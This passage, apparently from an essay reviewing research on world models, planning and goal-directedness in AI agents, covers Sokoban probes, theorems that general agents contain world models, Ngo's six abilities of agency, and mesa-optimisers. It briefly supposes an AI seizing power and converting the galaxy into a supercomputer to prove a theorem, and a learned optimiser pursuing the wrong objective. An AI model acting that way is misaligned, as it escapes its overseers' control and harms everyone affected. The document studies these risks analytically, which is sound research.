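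Trial and error works less well when mistakes are permanent. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file learns from the result too late to recover it. A short task with a trap, such as the first push in the small Sokoban room, can therefore provide better evidence of foresight than a long task in which the agent can undo everything. The trap should be unfamiliar, so that the agent can't avoid it just by following a stored rule, such as always making a backup.

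Partway through a task, researchers could also change what an action does and tell the agent. An agent that predicts consequences should revise the later steps that depend on that action before trying any of them, while one that relies on trial and error would continue until something failed. If the agent revises those steps, researchers would still need to edit its notes or activations to find out where the plan is stored.

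## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

The experiments described so far looked for models inside particular networks. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that any agent with certain abilities must have a model, however it was trained. Ngo predicts that capable agents trained without a model end up with an implicit one and plan with it. Such a proof would support the first part of this prediction, but the second part needs a separate argument.

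### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to events in a system, as a control tower responds to aircraft. The system's state *s* and the regulator's response *r* together determine an outcome. The best regulators minimize the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary. They proved that the simplest of these regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so r = h(s) for some function h.

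The proof is short. If a regulator gave two responses to the same state that led to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by favouring one response. If both responses led to the same outcome, a simpler regulator could use just one.

Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because the function h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. This is a very weak sense of "model". The table of 56 moves for the small Sokoban room is also a function from states to actions, but it predicts nothing. Even a regulator that gives the same response in every state would qualify if that response always worked. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, but called them "unnecessarily complex". Li and colleagues add that the theorem relies on premises very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

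Wentworth (2021) tried to repair the result in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. He considered a regulator that receives some information, decides what to remember, and only then learns which of many tasks it faces. If it must act optimally while remembering as little as possible, and the tasks are varied enough, its memory must contain only the probabilities of the system's possible states given what it first saw. These probabilities are an internal representation of the system's state, but they need not include how actions would change it.

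*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the system. Neither this version nor the original theorem shows that a capable agent must know the dynamics of its world.

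### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger result by considering agents that can pursue many goals. They assumed an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

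The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these to achieve in order, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal is a set of sequential goals, and is achieved by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

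The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every composite goal ψ with a depth of at most N, its policy π must satisfy

P(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · max_π′ P(π′ achieves ψ).

The maximum is the best that any policy π′ could do, and the regret bound lets the agent fall short of it by at most a fraction δ. With δ = 0.2, if the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time.

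The theorem is that such a policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability. If *p* is the true probability of reaching *s′* by taking action *a* in state *s*, and p̂ is the estimate, then for any N above 1,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimates therefore become more accurate as the agent handles deeper goals or gets closer to optimal performance. The proof does not depend on the agent's architecture or training.

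### Finding a probability from a series of bets

Richens and colleagues proved this by describing a procedure that extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. To estimate *p*, someone gives the agent a goal that amounts to a bet. The agent will go to state *s* and take action *a* a total of *n* times, returning to *s* after each try. Each time the action leads to *s′* counts as a success. The agent can achieve the goal in two ways:

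- take action *a* first, and then have at most *k* successes
- take a different action, *b*, first, and then have more than *k* successes.

The agent's first action therefore shows whether it is betting low or high. After that, it cannot affect the number of successes, because the goal fixes what it does in *s* and it can always return there. The number of successes X follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The best choice is to bet low if P(X ≤ k) is greater than P(X > k), and high otherwise.

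Suppose that *p* is 0.7 and *n* is 10. The chances of winning each bet are then:

| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 15.0% | 85.0% | High |
| **6** | 35.0% | 65.0% | High |
| **7** | 61.7% | 38.3% | Low |
| **8** | 85.1% | 14.9% | Low |

As *k* rises, an optimal agent bets high up to *k* = 6 and low from *k* = 7 onward. The first *k* at which it bets low, called k\*, is the median number of successes. To prove their general bound, Richens and colleagues estimate *p* as k\*/n, which is 0.70 here. Their published algorithm uses (k\* − ½)/n, which gives 0.65. The agent never states a probability, but it would switch at this point only if *p* were between about 0.65 and 0.74. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

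An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but only by a limited amount. If it bets low, the regret bound requires

P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X > k),

and the reverse holds if it bets high. In the example, an agent with δ = 0.2 must still switch at 7, because all the wrong bets fall too far short of the right ones. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. In general, k\* can differ from the average number of successes, np, by at most √(np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)). Dividing by *n* gives the theorem's error bound, since *n* tries make a goal of depth N = 2n + 1. Ten tries therefore mean a depth of 21, and for an optimal agent the bound guarantees an estimate within 0.145 of the truth.

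Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 random steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For agents that had learned from 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound. But the agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour. It doesn't show that agents trained without a model acquire one.

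### What the agent has to be good at

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimise only the next step. One such agent always takes the action most likely to lead straight to a target state. It would choose an action with a 70 per cent chance of success over one with a 20 per cent chance, but it would make the same choice if the first action's chance were 30 per cent, so its choice doesn't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind places no limit on any individual transition probability. Such an agent doesn't need a model of its world, though it might still have one.

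The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that is very good at only one task. Such an agent could ignore the flickering lamp in the warehouse described earlier, but an agent that satisfies the regret bound for all goals can't, because some goals are about the lamp.

Sokoban also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, because an agent that pushes a box into a corner can't return to the earlier position and repeat the push. Many actions outside games are irreversible too. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the Sokoban agents, even though researchers found part of a transition model in one of them.

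The need for deep goals causes another difficulty. Richens and colleagues point out that the estimates become arbitrarily accurate when N is large enough, even if δ is close to 1. But *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can keep to a single δ below 1 at every depth, at least if it follows a deterministic policy that considers only the current state and the goal. Such an agent can't satisfy the original theorem's premise at all depths, although the theorem still holds at any fixed depth.

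Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly *r* successes and exactly *r* + 1, and they require good performance only on goals that depend on that transition. For δ below ½, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

In the example with ten tries, an optimal agent first prefers the smaller number when *r* is 7. This gives an estimate of 7.5/11, or about 0.68, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.045. An agent could have accurate knowledge of the few transitions that matter for its work and be wrong about the rest. However, the procedure requires the true probability to certify a transition, so it is better suited to auditing an agent in a known environment than to learning about an unknown one.

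### Random choices, hidden states and fewer goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes three of the original assumptions, but each change has a drawback.

Richens and colleagues required a deterministic policy, which leaves out agents that choose at random. Cifuentes allows random choices if δ is below ½. Without that limit, an agent could toss a coin before every bet and still satisfy the regret bound, and its choices would reveal nothing. The new error bound is

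√( 2p(1 − p)L / n ) + 2L / 3n + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For ten tries and an optimal agent, this guarantees an error of at most 0.32, compared with 0.145 before. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the looser one still becomes useful with enough tries.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks identical and the agent can't tell where it is. The bets don't require skilful movement, because there is no time limit and an agent that moves at random will eventually take action *a* in state *s* as often as the goal requires. The agent only has to choose the right bet at the start, and for that it has to know *p*.

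A limitation of this version of the theorem is that the goals must still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has done so. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long, Cifuentes adds. Most real tasks have a time limit, so this version is less relevant to practical agents than it first appears.

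The third relaxation concerns how many goals the agent has to handle. In the original procedure, each bet combines a huge number of sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as three successes in a row or a single failure. If *p* = 0.7, three successes have a probability of 0.343 and one failure has a probability of 0.3, so an optimal agent bets on the successes. Four successes have a probability of only 0.240, so it then bets on the failure. These two choices place *p* between 0.682 and 0.725. With more such comparisons, the error falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues. But Cifuentes proved this only for deterministic agents and, unless the agent is optimal, required δ to be below ½, a condition he thinks a longer proof could remove.

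### Extracting a model and using one

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. Their result shows that if model-free training, in the sense used here, produces an agent that meets the conditions, someone could work out the dynamics from the agent's behavior. It doesn't rule out such training. They state that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

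An environment with 20 states and five actions, like the one in the experiment, has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With ten tries and ten values of *k* for each transition, a table of 20,000 entries could store the right first action for every bet in the original procedure. Another 400 entries could store which way to go from each state to reach every other. An agent that only looked up its actions in this table would choose perfectly in all these bets, and the procedure would extract a good model from it, even though the agent never predicts the result of an action.

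The obvious reply is that a general agent can't be a lookup table. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an agent that handles all of them can't store a separate answer for each. It has to compute answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are a natural candidate. This is a good reason to expect a broadly capable agent to use what it knows about dynamics. But the argument depends on the agent handling many goals, and the proofs require very few. The one by Richens and colleagues uses only *n* composite goals for each transition. Requiring fewer goals lets a theorem cover more agents, but it also makes the theorem's conditions easier for a lookup table to meet.

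Even an agent that uses its knowledge of dynamics may not be planning. For these bets, it could follow the rule "bet high if *k* is less than 0.7 times *n*". The rule contains the transition probability and gives the right answer whenever 0.7 times *n* is a whole number, but the agent can apply it without working through any sequence of future actions. Fully supporting Ngo's prediction would also require goals that an agent can achieve only by working out several different actions in advance.

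Three kinds of evidence could show whether an agent uses the model that an outsider extracts from it.

The simplest evidence that an agent uses a stored model is the same mistake appearing across tasks. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, their procedure recovers those beliefs, even if they are wrong. Suppose an agent's bets imply a probability of 0.5 for a transition whose true probability is 0.7. If the agent uses a single stored estimate, it should make the same error in other tasks that involve the transition, such as choosing between two routes. If it learned a separate habit for each task, there would be no reason to expect the errors to match.

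Researchers could also change the environment and let the agent see that the action now succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, without letting it practise any goals. An agent that uses a model should start betting low at 3 instead of 7 and avoid routes that depend on the action. A table would keep giving its old answers until someone replaced each one.

The most direct test is to change the representation inside the agent. If researchers can find the activations that encode the 70 per cent chance and change them to encode 30 per cent, the agent's bets and routes should change together. The Sokoban experiments came closest when researchers changed the activation at a wall and the network planned a route through it.

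Richens and colleagues object that such interventions risk circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts consistently to them must already have a causal model of its world. But the experimenters don't have to assume that the agent will adapt. Altering the activations may have no effect, or may disrupt the agent's behaviour without changing it as predicted. Either result would count against the claim that the agent uses the model.

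### Good directions from an impossible map

Research on sequence models shows that they can perform well without a coherent model of their world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always chose legal turns, and probes could usually identify the current junction from their activations, so by these measures they seemed to have learned the city's layout.

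The researchers then tested whether the models' directions were consistent with a single map. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same junction on the way to the same destination. It should also distinguish between routes that reach different junctions, by accepting some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. The taxi models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the models' directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

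The errors mattered when the researchers forced the models to take detours. Models trained on efficient routes often failed to reach the destination, although they had done very well without detours. A model trained on random routes handled detours much better and had a more coherent map, presumably because random routes had included more of the connections between streets.

A later study by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), found a similar gap in physics. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the paths of planets accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the law that best fitted them differed between samples of data.

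These results are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. In a fixed street network, a turn leads to a particular junction either always or never, so *p* is 1 or 0 and the error bound is zero. An agent that satisfied the regret bound for all goals in the city would therefore reveal an exact map. The taxi models' maps were wrong, so the models can't have satisfied the bound for all goals, and their failures on detours confirm this. They had learned to continue ordinary journeys, which is a much narrower ability than visiting any set of places in any required order from any starting point.

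The taxi results do undermine a looser claim people might draw from the theorem, that a system with a high score must have a world model. The models scored highly on ordinary journeys. They also had a world model in Li and colleagues' sense, because they represented the current junction, but their knowledge of where each turn led was unreliable. Detours test that knowledge better than many more ordinary journeys would.

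## What part does planning play in accounts of agency?

An agent could know exactly how its actions change the world and still have no goals of its own. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo distinguishes a system's design objectives, which are what its makers or evolution selected it to do well, from the goals the system itself wants to achieve. Insects, for example, contribute to complex societies by instinct, without understanding the purpose. The distinction matters for safety because Ngo is mainly concerned about AI that seeks power to achieve its own goals. Accounts of agency disagree about what it takes to have goals, and most don't require planning.

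### Ngo's six abilities

Ngo describes goal-directed agency as a combination of six abilities, each of which comes in degrees:

| Ability | A system with a lot of it | A system with little of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-awareness** | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model whose picture of the world leaves out the model itself |
| **Planning** | Considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones | A question-answerer that only ever plans to solve one subproblem and then the next |
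| **Consequentialism** | Decides which plan is best by the value of the outcomes | A person who keeps to a rule whatever the result |
| **Scale** | Takes account of effects over large distances and long times | An agent that cares only about small-scale events |
| **Coherence** | Is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best | A person torn between conflicting goals |
| **Flexibility** | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | An agent that makes one plan and sticks to it |

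Ngo calls the list a good starting point, not a complete definition. A calculator probably has none of the six abilities. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. One reader doubted that restricted planning would stop a system from being goal-directed. Ngo replied that a system should count as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the six abilities. Weak planning therefore makes a system less of an agent but doesn't disqualify it.

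Ngo's description of planning covers the variety of plans as well as their length. A chess program can look many moves ahead without considering any plan that goes beyond the board. People also consider a limited range of plans. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten, to make it more likely that at least one arrives, but might never think of it. Ngo uses this example to argue that an AI might also pursue its goals only within ordinary bounds.

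Ngo attributes this to how the agent thinks about its goal, but a reader suggested treating it as a lower degree of agency. Suppose two systems both want to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. One thinks about the proof, while the other first seizes power and turns the galaxy into a supercomputer. The reader would say the power-seeking system has more agency, partly because it considers more diverse and sophisticated plans. This view fits Ngo's own definition of planning well.

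### Considering plans and choosing between them

In Ngo's list, planning means considering possible courses of action, and consequentialism means choosing between them by their outcomes. He thinks a question-answering system could lack either one.

In the small Sokoban room, a system could consider multi-step plans or choose by outcomes without doing both. One system might write out hundreds of six-move sequences and pick the one that most resembles a set of human solutions, without working out where the box would end up. Another might compare the results of its possible first moves and pick the one that leaves the box nearest the target. This second system chooses entirely by outcomes, but it looks only one move ahead and pushes the box into the trap.

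Another reader asked whether a system needs self-awareness and planning before it can be consequentialist. Ngo describes consequentialism as selecting among plans, so it requires at least a little planning. But a single move can count as a very short plan, so a system can still be much more capable at planning than at consequentialism, or the reverse.

A system can list sequences of actions without knowing their effects. It needs knowledge of dynamics only to compare their outcomes, so in Ngo's scheme the need for a model comes mainly from consequentialism. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning includes both listing plans and comparing their outcomes, but it doesn't require the plans to be long or varied, so a network could meet it and still score low on Ngo's scale.

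### An objective inside the system

Ngo developed his list partly in response to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A training process is an optimiser because it searches for weights that improve a network's performance. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser.

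This test concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer, not the cap, searched for something that would. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that plants similarly only carry out responses that evolution selected, while human brains also run goal-directed optimisation. Humans can therefore do things completely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers.

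The difference should show up in unfamiliar settings. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to pursue red things instead. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would then navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to pursue its learned objective fairly reliably in new settings, because it works out its actions from that objective. But they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

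On this account, planning is only one kind of search. A translation system that generated ten versions of a sentence and picked the one with the highest internal score would be an optimiser, even though it planned no actions.

Ngo considers the definition promising but finds the idea of explicit representation "tricky", and asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. If "explicit" means the same for an objective as for a model, the system must have a separate component that scores outcomes. A brain or network with clear preferences might not have one. Hubinger and colleagues probably intend something looser, since they imagine an ordinary network learning an algorithm like TreeQN's tree search without engineers building it in. A looser meaning also needs a test, and one possible test is whether researchers can find the activations that encode the objective and, by changing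 them, change what the system pursues.

Ngo also objects that the definition doesn't distinguish "local" optimisers, such as gradient descent, from goal-directed planners, such as humans. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, repeatedly makes a small change to the network's current weights to reduce its error. It doesn't consider where different long sequences of changes would lead.

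A reader replied that Ngo's first three abilities add up to "an optimizer in disguise", because a system that judges plans by their outcomes still needs something to judge them by. In the reader's view, Hubinger and colleagues at least make this difficulty obvious, while Ngo's list hides it. Ngo agreed that this needed more work. He said his definition relies more on the system representing the values of its choices, but he didn't know how much of an improvement this was.

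Requiring a system to represent the values of its choices is an improvement in one respect, because a system could rate one route above another without containing a general function that scores any outcome. But the requirement is easy to meet. A model-free learner meets it by storing a value for each action, even though it may be acting purely from habit. Ngo's account excludes such habits only because it also requires planning and consequentialism, and these leave the objective unexplained.

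### Judging agency from outside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance avoids the question of what a system represents. On his view, people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. As Dung notes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), it can sometimes make more sense to think of a chess program as wanting to capture the opponent's queen. A player who does this can anticipate its moves without knowing anything about its code. Dung takes goals to be objective patterns in behaviour that an observer can discover, so they aren't a matter of opinion.

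Ngo objects that the stance works only for people who already know which goals a system is likely to have, and that this is a poor basis for predicting a network with a trillion parameters. A reader replies that goals have a special structure, such as being compressible, so there aren't that many to consider, but also complains that the stance gives no way to calculate how goal-directed a system is.

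MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, supply such a calculation. They measure how much better a proposed goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, with *n* possible actions, the score is

MEG = max_β E[ ln π_β(d|s) ] − ln(1/n), where π_β(d|s) ∝ exp(β · E[U|d,s]).

U is the proposed goal, written as a number for each outcome. π_β is the behaviour to expect from an agent that pursues U with a degree of competence β, and the first average is over what the system really does. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because π_β is the most random behaviour that achieves a given average of U.)

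In one example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, and the average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

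Since the score depends only on behaviour and its effects, a lookup table and a planner that behave identically get the same score. But the score is higher when success is unlikely to be an accident. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal, and the score of the best policy for that goal fell. With a larger goal area, more policies would have done well anyway, so doing well was weaker evidence of pursuing the goal.

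MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their measure of goal-directedness. Any deterministic system gets a perfect score if its proposed goal is simply to take the actions it takes, so scoring a language model on the goal of producing its own text would reveal little. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first action leads them to different parts of the environment. They therefore treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and suggest that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might identify its goals more reliably.

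In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead define agents causally, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

They also use a mouse, this time on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, and it ends up on that side with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times out of four, choosing left gives the 0.70 chance instead. A mouse that finds out about the change and switches to left passes the test, while one that always chooses right fails.

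A thermostat also fails, because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it can't adapt once its weights are frozen. A frozen network might still pass if it could detect the change from its observations and respond, as the meta-learning networks in the two-step task did when rewards changed.

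Kenton and colleagues offer adaptation as a test of whether a system influences something in a goal-directed way. The test resembles outcome devaluation, but a purely habitual learner can pass it, because the mouse in their example is allowed to discover the change over many trials. They note that Ngo has a much stronger kind of agency in mind.

The number of agents Kenton and colleagues find in a system can depend on how much detail an observer includes. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions using estimates from a "critic" of how good those actions are. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents with different objectives, while a coarser diagram, which they also consider accurate, contains one.

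On all these accounts, finding a plan inside a network could help observers predict how the network will behave in new conditions. But the plan would only be evidence that the network is an agent, because a system that behaved and adapted in the same way without planning would be just as much an agent.

### Learning from reward and acting for reasons

Some philosophers give more weight to how a system learned. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained by supervised learning, which copies correct answers, are not. Supervised learning improves each output separately, whereas reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, which is how much it helps bring about later situations in which the system can do well. A system trained this way uses the effects of its outputs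 to perform well over a whole episode.

On this argument, agency requires neither a model nor planning. A Sokoban agent that learned from reward never to push boxes into corners would count as an agent even if it never looked ahead. Taken strictly, the argument also implies that two networks with identical weights could differ in agency if one learned from reward and the other by imitation. The argument is therefore of little use for predicting what a finished network will do, though it may still explain why some networks have goals.

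In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) also describes a more demanding kind of agency, the ability to act for reasons, and argues that systems that use a model to search forward can have it. As Dung explains the argument, such a system represents which states follow from which actions and how good those states are, so it acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals.

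Dung thinks this sets the standard too low. Unconscious processes that control human movement also calculate possible outcomes, but people don't usually regard those calculations as their reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether all of this is necessary. A network could plan very well without being able to reflect on its reasons in this way.

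Dung's own account gives agency five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (acting without a prompt and learning for oneself), efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning and acting for reasons. One system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. To be an agent at all, a system needs only minimal goal-directedness in Dennett's sense, which even bacteria have.

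Dung's standard for minimal planning is unusually low. A system meets it if it has learned to be sensitive to instrumental value, as systems trained by reinforcement learning typically have. The Sokoban agent with the corner rule would count as a minimal planner, although it would not meet the definition used by Bush and colleagues. To score higher, a system needs coherent plans over longer periods.

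In Dung's account, knowledge of dynamics matters mainly for a high level of goal-directedness, which requires goal-directed control rather than habit. The system must independently represent how good outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and use both representations to calculate each action's expected value.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent, natural or artificial, by its ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. An agent must therefore represent what would happen if it acted differently, but it need not form long plans, since comparing two single actions could be enough.

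### Does it matter whether the model is explicit?

Few of these accounts discuss implicit models directly, so several of the answers below are inferences from their definitions:

| Account | Is planning necessary? | Is an implicit model enough? | Would an explicit model add anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ngo** | Not strictly, but more planning means more agency | Yes | No |
| **Hubinger and colleagues** | No, other kinds of search also count | Yes, but the objective must be explicit | No |
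| **Dennett** | No | Yes, and so is having no model | Only evidence |
| **MacDermott and colleagues** | No | Yes, and so is having no model | Only evidence |
| **Kenton and colleagues** | No | Yes, if the system can adapt | It might make adapting easier |
| **Butlin, on minimal agency** | No | Yes, and so is having no model | No |
| **Butlin, on acting for reasons** | Yes, as forward search | Probably | Perhaps a clearer case |
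| **Dung** | No | Yes for minimal agency, uncertain for goal-directed control | Possibly, for goal-directed control |
| ***Agency as a functional kind*** | No, comparing single actions may be enough | Probably | No |

The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* raises the possibility that goal-directed behaviour and model-based reinforcement learning are the same thing. Psychologists use "model-based" for choices that depend on predicted outcomes, and in that sense the two are close. But a network that learned from reward alone to predict outcomes could be model-based in this sense even though its training was model-free.

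An explicit model has its clearest advantage in meeting Dung's requirement for independent representations. In a conventional planner, one component predicts what happens and another scores the result, so an engineer can change either without changing the other. A network may mix prediction and scoring. In the Sokoban network, for example, the same activations mark a box's route and determine how strongly the network favours it.

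The network might store targets and the effects of pushes separately and combine them only when it forms a route, so mixing the two in this way doesn't prove that it lacks independent representations. Researchers could test this by changing the activations that mark a target's location. A network with independent representations should plan a route to the new location and still treat walls and pushes correctly. If they instead changed its representation of a push's effects, it should keep the same target and search for another way to reach it.

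## Do the systems studied so far meet the planning condition for agency?

The Sokoban network meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, but Ngo also asks how long and varied a system's plans are, and planning is only one of the six abilities he links to agency. Grading the network on all six shows how far its planning takes it towards agency.

### The Sokoban agent, ability by ability

The agent does well on the length of its plans but badly on their variety. Probes predicted most of its box moves 50 steps ahead, but every plan consists of steps and pushes on one kind of board. The plan also isn't an ordered list of actions. When Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action from one to ten steps ahead, the probes did only slightly better than a baseline. The network stores its plan square by square and often marks several routes at once, so the marks alone may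 not determine which route the agent will follow.

The agent is only partly consequentialist. It keeps routes that lead to a target and drops routes that lead to a wall, and with enough time to think, it passes up an immediate reward that would block a larger one. But the activations that determine which route it chooses don't include the penalty for each step.

The network has little self-awareness. It represents the agent's square and where the agent must stand to push a box, so it has some information about how its moves affect the board. Nothing suggests that it represents itself as the system making the choices. When it paces to gain time, it apparently does not represent that it is pacing.

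The system's concerns are small in scale, because nothing beyond the current level can affect its choices. Within a level, it does take account of distant squares and effects that come much later.

The agent is moderately coherent. Competition between directions usually leaves one route for each box, and the agent carries it out. But on one level it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target, and on another it walked three steps one way before turning back.

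The agent is also moderately flexible. It finds another way when researchers block its route, and it can handle some boards much larger than those it trained on. It can't take on a new goal, because its weights are fixed and its input can't include instructions.

Ngo guessed that AlphaStar was competent without understanding. That description only partly fits even this much simpler agent, because it works out where a push will lead before making it.

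### The chess network and language models

Without its search, Leela's network looks a few moves ahead along forcing lines. It sometimes computes a winning sacrifice but then outputs a safer move, which counts against its consequentialism and coherence. It can adapt to any reply because it processes each position afresh, but it keeps no plan between moves that it could adapt.

Language models that don't write out their reasoning can prepare a rhyme or a noun in advance, or trace a few steps through a graph. They do this on a wide range of subjects, but the plans are short, and no experiment has shown a model comparing the outcomes of several plans. Written reasoning allows much longer plans, but it also raises the question of how consistently a model works towards the goal in its instructions.

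Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate this from ability. A model that fails a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀),

where R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R\* is the score it would get by using its abilities fully. Suppose that a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and it actually builds 16.5 cm, then its goal-directedness is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

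To estimate R\*, the researchers tested each required skill separately, then simulated a model that applied every skill as well in the full task as in the separate tests. For example, models had to estimate the heights of blocks from noisy measurements, which they could repeat any number of times. Each of the eight models took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning included the statement that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each block only once and built a poor tower.

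Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and their ranking was similar across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. Both still scored very high on a task that replaced a fifth of their actions at random and sometimes interrupted them with irrelevant Wikipedia passages, which is good evidence of flexibility.

These scores are limited evidence of agency. They measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, but developers may also have trained it to be brief, which would discourage extra measurements. A score of 1 could also come from good habits rather than planning, since the formula doesn't depend on how the model chose its actions. The models date from early 2025, and Everitt and colleagues left out models trained for extended reasoning because these often made up the environment's responses.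 Newer systems could therefore score quite differently.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined a model's internal representations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes to a goal, reasoning in text before each move. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change its performance, and it fetched the key in every trial where it needed one to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games.

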